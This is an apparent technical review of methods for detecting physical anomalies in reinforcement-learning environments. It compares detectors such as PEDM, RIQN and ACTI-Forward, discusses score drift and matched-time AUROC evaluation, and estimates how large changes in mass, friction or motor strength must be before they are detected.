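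Danesh and Fern train a separate network for each coordinate of the observation. Each network takes the past observations, without the actions, and a quantile level τ, and predicts the τ-quantile of the coordinate's next value. It has a GRU with 64 memory cells between fully connected layers of 64 units, and training minimises the Huber variant of the quantile loss.

Each sample from the trained network is its predicted quantile at a τ drawn at random between 0 and 1. For the mass, τ = 0.08 gives an increase of about 3.6 and τ = 0.58 gives 5.2. Repeated draws reproduce the learned distribution, because values in its dense regions correspond to more of the range of τ.

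To forecast more than one step ahead, the network samples the next observation, adds it to its history, and repeats. An early error can distort every later prediction, so training uses scheduled sampling, which sometimes replaces true input observations with the network's own predictions. Danesh and Fern also tried averaging the samples at each intermediate step before feeding them back. This made the forecasts less variable but detected anomalies less well overall.

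The full detector has five such models, with different starting weights and training settings, and draws eight samples from each. Its score is the average absolute distance from the n = 40 samples to the actual observation, summed over the coordinates:

Aₜ = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖oₜ − ôₜ⁽ⁱ⁾‖₁

In their tests, four samples per model did worse than eight, and 32 or 128 brought no consistent improvement. If RIQN drew the same six increases as PEDM did for the mass, their distances from 2.5 would be 1.1, 2.7, 1.9, 3.5, 2.4 and 3.4. The average is 2.5, about twice PEDM's 1.21, because RIQN gives every sample equal weight while PEDM uses only the closest.

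Averaging also makes RIQN's score rise with the ensemble's own uncertainty. When the five models disagree, their samples spread out and the average distance grows, even if the observation falls in the middle. Wide but normal scatter raises the score in the same way.

### ACTI-Forward: likelihood, calibration and averaging

In their November study, Mittag and colleagues tested ACTI, a detector that combines a forward model with a second network that predicts the previous state from the next one. The second network brought no measurable benefit, so they recommend the control version, ACTI-Forward, which has a single forward model.

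This model is a small two-layer network that predicts the change of state from the current state and the commanded action. Least squares is the usual way to fit such a network. The detector treats its residuals e as draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, estimated from nominal residuals. Each transition then has the negative log-likelihood

iₜ = ½ eₜᵀ Σ⁻¹ eₜ + ½ ln det(2πΣ)

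Dividing by Σ puts the coordinates on a common scale, so a residual of 0.1 counts heavily in a coordinate that normally scatters by 0.01 and hardly at all in one that scatters by 1. Σ also accounts for correlations between the coordinates' errors.

Normal prediction errors vary over an episode, so the next operation compares iₜ with its usual value at the same time step:

zₜ = |iₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t)

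The mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) come from 20 nominal episodes per policy that were not used to fit the network. The final score is the average of the last 20 values of z, or of all values so far if the episode has produced fewer than 20.

With only one coordinate, the calibrated value is |e² − s²| / (√2 s²), where e is the residual and s is its normal standard deviation at that time step. For the mass, s is 1, so the weak motor gives z = 5.25/1.41 = 3.71 and the healthy one gives 0.53. A perfect prediction, with e = 0, would give 0.71, which is higher than the healthy motor's value for a residual of −0.5, because the absolute value also counts unusually small errors as deviations. This could help detect a fault that makes the motion more predictable, such as a limb that stops moving.

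The first faulty step has little effect on the 20-step average. If the disturbances are independent, z averages 0.68 in normal operation, and its 20-step average has a standard deviation of 0.16. One value of 3.71 after 19 typical ones raises the 20-step average only to 0.84. If the fault continues under the same conditions, that average is about 3.5 standard deviations above normal after five steps and about 14 after twenty.

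### The same transition under every formula

In the table's third case, the motor is healthy but the motion is harder to predict, as it might be when a foot strikes the ground. The average increase is still 5, but the normal scatter and the spread of the six samples are both three times as wide. The observed increase is 2.5, the same as with the weak motor. For ACTI-Forward, the table assumes that this noisy moment comes at the same time step in every episode.

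| Score | Healthy motor, observed 4.5 | Weak motor, observed 2.5 | Healthy motor at a noisy moment, observed 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, squared error | 0.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| PEDM, nearest of six samples | 0.01 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| Ensemble disagreement, variance | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Recurrent network, absolute error | 0.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| RIQN, average over six samples | 0.83 | 2.50 | 3.07 |
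| ACTI-Forward, before averaging | 0.53 | 3.71 | 0.22 |

The sizes of the scores can't be compared between rows, because each detector has its own threshold. A fairer comparison is how often a normal step from the same state would score at least as high as the weak-motor step. With these predictions and samples, that happens about 1.2% of the time for the single network, the recurrent network, RIQN and ACTI-Forward. All four formulas respond to the size of the residual here, so they rank this step identically. For PEDM it happens about 2.4% of the time, because the lowest sample, 3.6, is 1.4 below the mean, while the highest, 6.0, is only 1.0 above it. An increase of 7.1 therefore already scores as high as one of 2.5.

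The detectors differ more clearly on the harmless but noisy step. Squared and absolute error can't distinguish it from the fault. RIQN does worse, scoring the harmless step above the faulty one. Its networks have learned that wide scatter is normal there, but its score is an average distance that isn't adjusted for that scatter. Subtracting half the average distance between pairs of samples, as the standard continuous ranked probability score does, would lower the scores to 1.9 for the fault and 1.4 for the harmless step.

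PEDM gives the noisy moment a lower score because one of the wider samples is close to the observation. ACTI-Forward gives it a lower score because earlier errors at that time step were also large. But if a runner's feet strike the ground at different time steps in different episodes, μ(t) and σ(t) mix impacts with smooth motion, and an impact can again look abnormal.

The table also leaves out variation in the commands. Suppose the policy sometimes commands 0.6 instead of 1 from the same state. A healthy motor then adds 3 cm/s, the same as the weak motor adds at full command. RIQN doesn't receive the command, so it would learn that an increase of 3 cm/s is sometimes normal, unless earlier observations reveal which command is coming. PEDM and ACTI-Forward receive the command, so they still predict an increase of 5 cm/s when it is 1.

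## What can make a detection figure misleading?

A detector's score can rise when nothing is wrong, for example when a foot strikes the ground. If such moments come mostly late in an episode, a fault that starts partway through will seem to cause a rise that would have happened anyway. Published figures can also mislead about the size of a fault, because the same severity value means a different change on different tasks.

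### Scores that rise with time

A lunar lander falls, brakes with its engines and then touches the ground. A forward model may predict the fall well and the touchdown badly, so its errors can grow over the episode even when the craft is healthy. This growth is called score drift. Mittag and colleagues report in the November 2026 study that model errors typically rise later in a run, particularly near contacts and the end of the episode.

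Drift matters because of the way many experiments compute AUROC. Danesh and Fern (2021) and Nasvytis and colleagues (2024) counted the steps before the fault began as normal and the steps after it as anomalous, within the same run. Every anomalous step therefore came later than every normal step it was compared with. Both studies started the fault at a random moment, but the anomalous steps still came later, so the problem remains.

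If drift alone makes normally distributed scores average half a standard deviation higher after the onset than before it, the AUROC is 0.64 with no fault. A real fault that adds another half standard deviation raises the AUROC to 0.76, although the fault alone would give only 0.64. Downward drift can hide a fault: if drift lowers the average score after the onset by half a standard deviation and the fault raises it by the same amount, the AUROC is 0.5 and the fault looks undetectable.

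### Testing detectors on healthy runs

One can test for drift by labeling the later part of fault-free runs as anomalous and computing the AUROC. A detector whose scores don't depend on time should get 0.5. In the July 2026 benchmark, Mittag and colleagues did this for eight detectors on LunarLander, with the false onset at step 166 of 500.

| Detector | What the score measures | AUROC on healthy runs |
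|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov divergence | how fast nearby trajectories spread apart | 0.812 |
| PEDM | distance to the nearest sampled prediction | 0.675 |
| Ensemble disagreement | spread among several predictions | 0.669 |
| Mahalanobis distance | distance from the average normal state | 0.661 |
| Time-series features | unusual statistics over recent steps | 0.642 |
| CUSUM | accumulated departures from the normal average | 0.637 |
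| Autoencoder | error after compressing and rebuilding the state | 0.457 |
| Kernel density | rarity of the state in normal runs | 0.376 |

Five detectors, including PEDM, had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68. In the point-mass example, the mass has to rise by 11 to 15% before single signed residuals give the same AUROC, so drift alone can look like a moderate physical change. The kernel density detector's scores drifted the other way, perhaps because a landed craft stays in a state that is common in normal runs. The autoencoder's result was consistent with no drift.

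In November, Mittag and colleagues repeated the test with fifteen detectors on six tasks. Eight of the detectors separated the early steps of healthy runs from the late ones with statistical significance. PEDM failed again, while ensemble disagreement and a single forward model passed. A significant result means the drift was consistent, but it may still have been small.

ACTI, the detector with a forward and a backward model, also failed. This is surprising, because it already compares each score with the usual score at the same time step. It may have failed because this calibration matches only the mean and standard deviation at each step, so the shape of the score distribution can still change over the episode.

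### Comparing the same moment in two runs

Matched-time comparison removes the advantage that drift gives to later steps. The experimenters pair every faulty run with a healthy run that uses the same random seed, then compare the two runs' scores over the same time steps after onset. A touchdown that raises the score at step 300 can do so in both runs.

On LunarLander, this lowered the average AUROC over nine kinds of anomaly from 0.935 to 0.874 for PEDM and from 0.901 to 0.539 for the Lyapunov detector. PEDM was therefore mostly detecting the anomalies, while the Lyapunov detector had mainly been separating early steps from late ones.

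The July benchmark also defines a cruder correction, which subtracts the AUROC on healthy runs from the original figure and adds 0.5. For PEDM's averages, this gives 0.935 − 0.675 + 0.5 = 0.76, well below the matched-time result. The correction is too harsh on good detectors because an AUROC can't exceed 1, so even a perfect detector with PEDM's drift would get only 0.825.

Mittag and colleagues checked that matched-time comparison preserved the real signal by shuffling the "faulty" and "healthy" labels within 25-step blocks of each pair of runs. They repeated this 1,000 times in the November study. All fifteen detectors did significantly better with the true labels than with shuffled ones. Setting the fault severity to zero reproduced the healthy runs exactly, so differences between paired runs came from the injected fault.

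Matched-time comparison stops drift from favouring the faulty run, but drift can still make the two runs harder to tell apart. The July benchmark's AUROC pools all the steps after onset, so a faulty score at step 200 is also compared with a healthy score at step 300. Suppose a healthy run scores 1, 3 and 5 at three steps and a fault adds 1 to each, giving 2, 4 and 6. Every faulty score is higher than the healthy score at the same step, yet the AUROC is only 6/9, or 0.67.

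The two runs also diverge once the fault begins. A lander with a stuck engine may still be flying at step 300 when its healthy counterpart has landed, so the comparison includes the fault's later effects. In the July benchmark, the best matched-time AUROC for a stuck actuator, 0.919, came from the kernel density detector, which uses only states, not transitions. Mittag and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean it can identify actuator faults. The detector responded to the unusual states that the fault had moved the craft into.

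Matched-time comparison with a healthy run can correct for drift in an experiment. In the field, there is no healthy copy of the current run, so a deployed detector that compares its score with a threshold is still affected by drift.

### A benefit that shrank

The evaluation method can change how much a detector appears to benefit from receiving the policy's commands. In a pilot with one policy, Mittag and colleagues compared steps before and after the change began and found that commands raised the AUROC by about 0.09. In a matched-time comparison with ten policies per task, the gain was 0.010.

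Drift may explain part of the difference. ACTI, which receives the commands, failed the test on healthy runs, while the version without commands passed. Comparing early and late steps could therefore have favoured ACTI for reasons unrelated to faults. But the number of policies also changed, so the two results don't show how much of the 0.09 came from drift and how much from the choice of one particular policy.

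### What a severity value stands for

Both 2026 studies set the size of a fault with a severity σ between 0 and 1, but what σ means depends on the fault and the task. In dynamics scaling, σ = 0.5 multiplies every change of state by 1.75. For a stuck actuator on LunarLander, it gives each command a 50% chance of being replaced by an earlier one. On HalfCheetah, σ instead determines how many of the action's six coordinates freeze.

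The meaning of σ can also differ between papers. Both studies include a fault called action-conditioned dynamics, which alters the motion only when the policy issues certain commands. At σ = 0.5, the July version of the fault increases the affected state changes to 175% of their normal size, while the November version reduces them to 60%.

Nasvytis and colleagues grade noise by how much it reduces the policy's return. Light, medium and strong noise reduce it by about 1%, 25% and 50%, even after the policy has trained with that noise. The noise is present from the start of each test run, and the change that the detector has to find is only in the correlation between successive disturbances. "Strong" therefore describes the background noise, not the size of that change.

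Danesh and Fern changed physical parameters, but some of their ranges include changes close to zero. For the four Bullet robots, gravity ranges from its normal value of 9.8 to 10.5 metres per second squared. If the values are evenly spread, about one run in seven changes gravity by 1% or less. An AUROC averaged over these runs can't be read as the AUROC for a 7% increase, the largest in the range.

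### Why dynamics scaling is a poor substitute

Dynamics scaling enlarges changes of state and writes them back into the simulator, which alters positions directly. A change in mass, friction or motor strength affects position only indirectly, by changing forces and accelerations and therefore velocity.

At a speed of 1 metre per second, the point mass normally advances by about 0.05 metres and gains 0.05 metres per second in one step of 0.05 seconds. Dynamics scaling at σ = 0.1 raises both numbers by 15%, to 0.0575. A motor that is 15% stronger also raises the gain in velocity to 0.0575, but the mass still advances by about 0.05 metres. Under dynamics scaling, a forward model that has learned how velocity changes position therefore has a position error to detect as well as a velocity error.

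Scaling the dynamics by 15% and changing the mass by 15% differ most in their effects at constant speed. There, a heavier load leaves no residual, but the scaling still moves the body 15% too far at every step. A detector may therefore find the scaling easily and miss the change in mass on the same task.

### Choosing severities before testing detectors

Researchers who pick fault sizes after seeing the results can, even unintentionally, choose the range in which their own detector looks best. To avoid this, Mittag and colleagues set the fault sizes for the November study before they tested any detector.

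The researchers ran a pilot policy at many fault severities, with 20 random seeds, and measured each fault's effect on the recorded data. For some faults, this was the distance between the states of the faulty and healthy runs. For others, it was the gap between commanded and executed actions. They fitted a curve that could only stay level or rise with severity, then used it to choose five severities with effects of about 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the largest effect.

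Mittag and colleagues excluded a combination of fault and task if the fault's effect clearly fell as its severity rose, if they couldn't find five distinct levels, or if strong settings made the simulation unstable. Of 54 combinations, 39 passed. The original plan required at least six usable faults per task, which proved impossible, so they lowered the minimum to four after seeing which combinations had passed but before testing the detectors.

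Dynamics scaling passed on LunarLander, Acrobot and Breakout, but instability ruled it out on HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Ant. This may happen because an enlarged movement can place a foot inside the floor, and the physics engine then pushes it out with a very large force. It may still be possible to simulate a moderate change in mass or friction on these bodies, since an experimenter can change those parameters directly.

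This procedure prevents one kind of bias but doesn't put the faults on a common scale. The five levels only rank the effects within one combination, and they come from a single pilot policy, so the same level can disturb one task much more than another. Even at the weakest level, PEDM had an average AUROC of 0.827, so finding the smallest detectable change would require milder faults.

### What a comparable figure must state

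To be usable, a detection figure needs to come with the physical parameter that changed and the factor by which it changed, such as "torso mass × 1.2" or "joint damping × 1.5". It also needs to come with the time the change began and the source of the normal scores, because a comparison with earlier steps of the same run can include drift.

The amount of noise affects a detection figure just as much. In the point-mass example, halving the noise raises the AUROC for a 10% heavier mass from 0.63 to 0.74, with no change to the fault or the detector. Chobanov noted in 2023 that research had focused on noise-free environments with deterministic transitions. The November study added noise to the actions on every task, in addition to the disturbances in its MuJoCo simulations. On tasks with discrete commands, it made 5% of the actions random.

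Reports of alarms or detection delays should include the alarm threshold and its false-alarm rate. Danesh and Fern used one CUSUM setting, with a threshold of 0.01 and an allowance of 0.0018 for normal variation. In their tests of physical changes, RIQN's false-alarm rate ranged from 0.07 on Ant to 0.16 on CartPole. A shorter delay on one of these tasks could therefore result from an alarm that triggers more easily rather than a fault that is easier to detect.

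An experiment with thousands of time steps may have tested only one policy. The July benchmark has 20 faulty runs per anomaly, each with 334 steps after onset, which gives 6,680 anomalous scores. They all come from one policy and one set of fitted detectors, so they aren't 6,680 independent tests. In November, Mittag and colleagues treated each policy as a single observation and refitted the detectors for each one. Danesh and Fern's 1,000 runs per fault can give a precise average for their policy, but they can't show whether another policy on the same robot would give a similar result.

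## How large must a change in mass or friction be before it is detected?

The experiments don't give a single threshold in kilograms or percent. In the most detailed test, on LunarLander, a detector could barely recognise single steps in which every change of state was 15% too large, but it recognised them well once the changes of state had more than doubled. A 2021 study found that 20% changes in mass were hard to detect on two running robots. There is even less evidence on floor friction, and the physics of contact suggests that some large changes would have no observable effect.

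In the table, a factor of 1 is normal and the scores are AUROC, with 0.5 as chance.

| What changed | Factor | Task | Detector and date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change of state | 1.15 | LunarLander | PEDM, July 2026 | 0.608 |
| Every change of state | 1.30 | LunarLander | PEDM, July 2026 | 0.714 |
| Every change of state | 1.60 | LunarLander | PEDM, July 2026 | 0.826 |
| Every change of state | 1.90 | LunarLander | PEDM, July 2026 | 0.882 |
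| Every change of state | 2.20 | LunarLander | PEDM, July 2026 | 0.927 |
| Every change of state | average of five levels | LunarLander | PEDM, November 2026 | 0.790 |
| Every change of state | average of five levels | Acrobot | PEDM, November 2026 | 0.948 |
| Body mass | 0.8 and 1.2 | HalfCheetah, Hopper | GalilAI, 2021 | poor detection |
| Cart mass | 3 | CartPole | policy with dropout, 2021 | 0.701 |
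| Cart mass | 9 | CartPole | policy with DropConnect, 2021 | 0.781 |
| Pendulum mass | 5 | Pendulum | policy with dropout, 2021 | 0.684 |
| Pendulum mass | 5 | Pendulum | policy with DropConnect, 2021 | 0.596 |
| Pendulum mass | 0.05 | Pendulum | ensemble of policies, 2021 | 0.573 |
| Gravity | 5 | CartPole | policy with dropout, 2021 | 0.685 |
| Gravity | 8 | CartPole | policy with DropConnect, 2021 | 0.824 |
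| Gravity | 10 | CartPole | ensemble of policies, 2021 | 0.772 |
| Gravity | 5 | Pendulum | policy with dropout, 2021 | 0.661 |
| Mass, length, gravity, top speed | random; mass 0.1 to 10 | Pendulum | PEDM, 2025 | 0.700 |
| Masses, length, gravity | random; masses 0.1 to 10 | CartPole | PEDM, 2025 | 0.647 |
| Gravity, wind, turbulence | random; gravity 0.01 to 1.2 | LunarLander | PEDM, 2025 | 0.632 |

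Only the July sweep and GalilAI vary the strength of a change while keeping the task and detector the same. The other rows give either a single setting or an average over many. These results don't support a general threshold, because the two graded experiments change different quantities on different bodies. Scores from different studies aren't directly comparable, because each study computes them differently.

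### The LunarLander sweep

In the July benchmark, Mittag and colleagues tested dynamics scaling at five strengths, with 20 runs at each strength and the same policy and detector. They computed the scores by matched-time comparison.

At a factor of 1.15, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous steps also flagged 69.5% of the healthy ones, or about 232 of the 334 steps after onset. This false-alarm rate fell to 56.4% at 1.30, 39.7% at 1.60, 28.7% at 1.90 and 17.0% at 2.20. Even for the strongest change in the sweep, catching 95% of the anomalous steps individually would produce about 57 false alarms per run.

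In these results, detection improves gradually as the change gets larger, with no sudden cutoff. A factor of 1 leaves the run unchanged, so its AUROC is 0.5. The first 15% increase adds 0.108 and the next 15% adds 0.106. Further increases add progressively less, with a gain of only 0.045 between 1.90 and 2.20. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives an AUROC of 0.8 at a factor of about 1.5 and 0.9 at about 2.0, but the data give no reason to choose either factor as the threshold.

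Changes below 15% could be harder to detect than these figures suggest. PEDM's squared score responds only weakly to small changes, so the AUROC may rise very slowly at first and then faster before the factor reaches 1.15. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, which introduced PEDM, focuses on detecting severe perturbations of the environment rather than changes of a few percent.

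Another test in the July benchmark scaled the motion only at steps where the policy commanded the main engine. PEDM's AUROC was then 0.636. Much of the drop may be dilution. If a fault alters a share p of the steps and the others score like healthy steps, the overall figure is

AUROC = p A + (1 − p) / 2

where A is the AUROC on the altered steps alone. With A = 0.927, as at the strongest setting of the sweep, the formula gives 0.636 when the engine fires at about a third of the steps. A fault can thus be large and still produce a low score because it acts only some of the time.

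### Ten policies and a second task

In November, Mittag and colleagues repeated the scaling test with ten policies per task and five strengths, and reported the average over the five strengths. PEDM scored 0.790 on LunarLander (95% confidence interval 0.764 to 0.821), and the five July scores average 0.791. The match is partly luck, because the strengths and the noise differed, but it suggests that the July policy was not unusual.

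PEDM scored 0.948 on Acrobot (interval 0.942 to 0.953). A single forward model without an ensemble also scored higher on Acrobot (0.868) than on LunarLander (0.686).

The physics of the two tasks is a plausible explanation. Scaling multiplies motion, so it has no effect on a body at rest. Acrobot keeps swinging, while a lander slows down and eventually touches the ground. Acrobot also advances 0.2 seconds per step, ten times as long as LunarLander, so its state changes more between observations and a given percentage makes a larger absolute difference. The five strengths also differed between the tasks.

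A slow change was harder to detect than a sudden one. When the factor rose to its full value over 200 steps, PEDM's average fell to 0.894 on Acrobot and 0.729 on LunarLander. Many of the steps counted as anomalous come early in the increase, when the motion is still close to normal.

Mittag and colleagues also tried the opposite kind of change on Acrobot, shrinking the motion whenever the policy issued one particular command. No detector scored above 0.65, and PEDM scored 0.622. Dilution probably contributed to the low scores here too, since the policy issued that command at only some steps.

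### A 20% change in body mass

Sontakke and colleagues changed the mass itself instead of scaling the motion. They trained GalilAI on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker with floors of varying friction but constant body mass. They then changed the mass and counted in how many of ten runs, each with a different random seed, GalilAI classified the environment as new.

GalilAI detected masses far from normal with high accuracy, but it did poorly on the cheetah and the hopper at 0.8 and 1.2 times the normal mass. This is the closest these studies come to measuring a threshold for mass, but it shows only that changes of up to at least 20% in either direction are hard to detect on those two bodies.

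GalilAI had this difficulty even though it chooses its own experiments. The simulated robots learned to do headstands to test for mass. A body that stays in one place behaves much the same on a slippery floor as on a rough one, so any difference in its behavior is more likely to come from its mass.

To detect changes in gravity, the agents learned to let themselves fall, since a falling body accelerates at the same rate whatever its mass. Detection was still limited when gravity was close to its normal 9.8 metres per second squared, and improved as gravity moved further from that value. Wind was easier to detect, especially for the cheetah, and some agents used their bodies as sails.

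Sontakke and colleagues compared GalilAI with a baseline that trains one ensemble of forward models in the normal environment and another in the test environment, then measures how far apart their predicted distributions are. The baseline did worse, with low detection accuracy or many false positives. Its threshold may partly explain this, because the method sets it at the average difference over several training runs, and a good share of those differences would normally be above the average.

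A forward model might still detect a 20% change. GalilAI sorts whole trajectories into two groups, and the effect of the new mass has to stand out from the variation that different floors cause. The earlier example of a motor-driven mass has ideal conditions, with known noise and a steady push. There, CUSUM needs about 9 steps to detect that the mass has been multiplied by 0.8, and 20 steps for 1.2. A running robot's data is much messier, but the robot also produces many more steps.

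### Why a lighter body is easier to detect

The two delays differ because acceleration is inversely proportional to mass. Halving the mass doubles the velocity increment per step from 0.05 to 0.10 metres per second, which shifts the residual by five standard deviations. Doubling the mass halves the increment to 0.025 metres per second, which shifts the residual by two and a half.

Increasing the body's mass can shift the residual by at most five standard deviations, because a body too heavy to move falls short of the prediction by exactly the 0.05 that the motor would normally have added. A mass ten times the normal one shifts it by 4.5. If the motor pushes at a fifth of full strength, the limit drops to one standard deviation, so a single step gives only weak evidence of even an enormous load.

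The smallest detectable change in mass depends on both the detector and how hard the policy drives the motors, and it should differ between added and removed weight. An experiment that tests only heavier bodies, or averages the results for heavier and lighter ones, would not show this difference.

### Large factors, one setting at a time

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed one physical parameter at a time, multiplying or dividing it by 2 to 10 on CartPole and by 2 to 20 on Pendulum.

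Their detectors measure the uncertainty of the policy network and use no forward model. The uncertainty is the spread of the network's outputs over several passes. Dropout switches off some of the network's units at random on each pass, DropConnect switches off individual connections, and an ensemble compares separately trained copies. Like ensemble disagreement in a forward model, these scores don't depend on what happens after the action. A heavier cart can raise them only by leading the policy into states unlike those it was trained on.

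The table gives the average of five trials for each setting. The paper also highlights the best trial, which can score much higher than the average. For example, with eight times the normal gravity on CartPole, the DropConnect scores averaged 0.824 but ranged from 0.693 to 0.992. DropConnect and the ensemble each had their highest average, about 0.88, with a pole four times its normal length, and these were the highest averages in the study.

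On Pendulum, the ensemble scored only 0.573 when the mass fell to a twentieth of normal. A forward model should detect this change very easily, because the same torque accelerates the lighter pendulum 20 times as much. The low score therefore shows how much a detector can miss by using only the policy's uncertainty, and is little guide to how visible the change is in the motion.

The score for CartPole rises from 0.701 to 0.781 as the cart goes from three to nine times its normal mass, but the detector also changes from dropout to DropConnect, so these rows don't show how detection varies with the size of the change. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro also planned their evaluation around versions of the tasks on which the trained policy fails, which leaves out milder changes. The smallest changes in their design were a halving and a doubling, so the study can't show what happens with a change of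 10 or 20%.

### Random draws from wide ranges

The 2025 tests in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* cover even wider ranges. For each task, the researchers ran 1,000 normal episodes and 500 with randomly drawn parameters. On Pendulum, mass could range from a tenth to ten times normal, and gravity from a hundredth to five times normal. The results pool all these draws, so there is no separate score for mass.

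The paper compares PEDM with its own detector, COTD, which consists of five networks. Each network compresses the observed next state and reconstructs it using the current state. The reconstruction tends to be poor when the transition was rare in training. COTD raises an alarm only if all five reconstruction errors exceed a threshold that the researchers set using normal episodes.

COTD scored 0.696 on Pendulum, 0.737 on CartPole and 0.714 on LunarLander. PEDM scored about the same on Pendulum (0.700) but lower on CartPole (0.647) and LunarLander (0.632).

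These are low scores for such large changes. If the draws were spread evenly over the range, about four in five of the pendulum masses were more than double the normal value. The scores may be low because a pendulum's mass matters only while the motor pushes, and a policy that has balanced the pendulum upright needs very little torque. The experiment ends each episode at the first alarm and counts it as one true or false positive, so the scores seem to be per episode, unlike the step-by-step scores of 2026.

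The only parameter listed for Ant is the scaling of motor torque, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal. PEDM scored 0.853 on these changes and COTD scored 0.860. The paper also tested random disturbances of the policy's actions in another 500 episodes per task. PEDM detected these slightly better than the parameter changes on Pendulum, CartPole and LunarLander, with scores between 0.663 and 0.733, but worse on Ant, where it scored 0.744.

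The guarantee in the paper's title does not establish how large a change must be before it is detected. The paper states that the user can choose the detector's true-positive rate in advance, but this can't hold for changes of every size, because the calibration uses only normal episodes, which contain no information about how far a slightly heavier pendulum would shift the errors. Calibration of this kind can limit false alarms, but how often the detector catches a 5% change in mass has to be measured by experiment.

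### Friction in the joints

GalilAI provides some direct evidence on joint friction. Besides the running robots, Sontakke and colleagues used a simulated robot that handles a block with three fingers, each with three joints. During training, either the mass or the size of the block varied while the joint damping stayed at 0.5. The researchers then changed the damping to simulate a defective actuator.

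GalilAI never raised a false alarm at the normal damping of 0.5. As with body mass, it detected larger changes more often, and detection was weak near the normal value. A forward model should show a similar pattern, because a larger change in damping produces a larger residual at the same speed.

### Friction under the feet

None of the scores in the table is for floor friction alone. In GalilAI, friction varies during training, and the method has to learn to ignore it. *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) tests trained policies on HalfCheetah and Ant with friction coefficients from 0.1 to 50, but it doesn't score friction separately from changes in gravity, wind and limb size. Even a separate score for that range would be hard to interpret, because contact behavior doesn't change in proportion to the friction coefficient.

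While a foot grips the floor, friction supplies whatever sideways force the movement needs, up to a limit of μN, where μ is the friction coefficient and N is the force pressing the foot down. Once the foot slides, the sideways force equals μN. A change in μ therefore affects the motion only if the foot slides with either the old or the new value.

Suppose a runner presses its foot down with 100 newtons and never needs more than 40 newtons sideways. With a friction coefficient of μ = 1, the floor can supply up to 100 newtons sideways. If μ falls to 0.5, the limit drops to 50 newtons, but every transition stays the same, so no detector can find the change. At μ = 0.35, the limit is 35 newtons, and the foot begins to slip during the hardest pushes.

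For this gait, a drop in friction becomes detectable at μ = 0.4, a fall of 60%. Every coefficient from 0.4 to 50 would produce the same motion, so no increase in friction is detectable. Simulated contacts are often slightly soft, which lets a gripping foot creep and may leave a faint signal, but the main effect begins when the foot slips. Mass has no sharp threshold, because even a slightly heavier body accelerates a little differently whenever a motor pushes it.

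If the body already slides in normal operation, a small change in friction is easy to detect. A body sliding on a level floor with a friction coefficient μ of 0.4 loses 0.196 m/s in a 0.05-second step. A 10% fall in μ reduces that loss by about 0.02 m/s, which is twice the noise in the earlier example. By comparison, a 10% rise in mass shifted the residual by less than half the noise.

A useful test would change only the friction coefficient, in small steps above and below its normal value, and record the ratio of sideways to downward force at the feet in normal runs. Slipping, and with it detection, should begin when the coefficient falls to the highest ratio recorded. The test would need to include several policies, because two policies on the same robot could have very different ratios.

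The researchers should also score the sliding steps separately. If the feet slide at 10% of the steps and the other steps look normal, even a detector that flags every sliding step can't exceed an overall AUROC of 0.55. A rule that adds up evidence over time could still detect the change in such a run.

The way the simulator computes friction can also invalidate the test. By default, MuJoCo gives a contact the larger of the two surfaces' friction coefficients. If the foot's coefficient is at least as high as the floor's, lowering only the floor's doesn't change the contact friction, so there is no change for the detector to find.

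## How large must an actuator change be before it is detected?

A weaker motor alters the motion whenever the policy commands torque, while a change in floor friction affects it only if a foot slides. The size of the residual depends on the command as well as the fault, so the percentage of motor strength lost doesn't by itself determine whether a detector will detect the fault. The experiments don't establish the smallest detectable loss of strength. In 2026, detectors recognised jammed motors well on the MuJoCo robots, but some faults that affect a single command were hard to find.

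### Four faults and their residuals

In each step, the healthy motor of the point mass adds 5u cm/s, where u is the command between −1 and 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm/s. A forward model that receives the command predicts 5u, and four different faults leave these average residuals:

| Fault | u = 1 | u = 0 | u = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor at 80% of its strength | −1 | 0 | 1 |
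| Motor stuck at 0.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Push of 0.1 added to every command | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Motion cut to 60% when u is above 0.5 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The weak motor's residual grows with the command and changes sign when the command does. A motor at 120% strength produces residuals of the same size but opposite sign, so a detector that squares the residuals detects both faults equally easily.

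A stuck motor produces no residual when the policy commands the value at which it jammed. If the motor jammed at 0.5 and the policy always commanded 0.5, nobody could detect the jam from the motion. More varied commands provide more evidence of the jam.

A constant push leaves the same residual at every command, which suits a rule that adds up signed residuals. For a push of 0.1, the delay rule gives 55 steps whatever the policy commands, whereas the delay for a weak motor grows as the commands get smaller. However, many simulators clip actions to the range from −1 to 1, so a push has no effect if the policy already commands the limit in that direction. A constant residual also cannot be distinguished from a constant bias in the forward model.

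In 2021, Danesh and Fern imitated wind on the Bullet robots by adding a value to the action. Real wind pushes on the whole body, even when the motors are off, so their wind results for these robots are better evidence about a motor offset than about real wind.

### What the policy commands and what the motor does

Suppose the policy commands 1 while the motor is stuck at −0.5. A forward model that receives the command predicts that the mass's velocity will rise by 5 cm/s, but it falls by 2.5 cm/s, so the residual is −7.5 cm/s. If the model received the executed action instead, it would predict the fall correctly and the residual would be zero, because the mass's dynamics are unchanged and only the link between policy and motor has failed.

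In both 2026 studies, Mittag and colleagues withhold the executed action from the detectors, so PEDM must infer a jam from the motion. Someone with a record of the executed actions could find the jam by comparing them with the commanded actions.

If an experimenter lowers the actuator gain to 0.8, the simulator may still record an executed action of 1 rather than the reduced torque, so a forward model that receives the recorded action still has a residual. On a robot with torque sensors, a second forward model could predict motion from measured torque. A weak motor would leave a residual only in the model that receives commands, while a heavier load would leave one in both. Comparing the two residuals would distinguish a loss of gain from a rise in mass, which commands and motion alone can't always do.

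### Motor strength in the Bullet robots

Danesh and Fern list motor-power fault settings of 1.5 for Ant, 0.6 for HalfCheetah, 0.65 for Hopper and 0.35 for Walker2D. They don't say whether these are multipliers. If they are, Ant's motors become 50% stronger and Walker2D's lose 65% of their strength.

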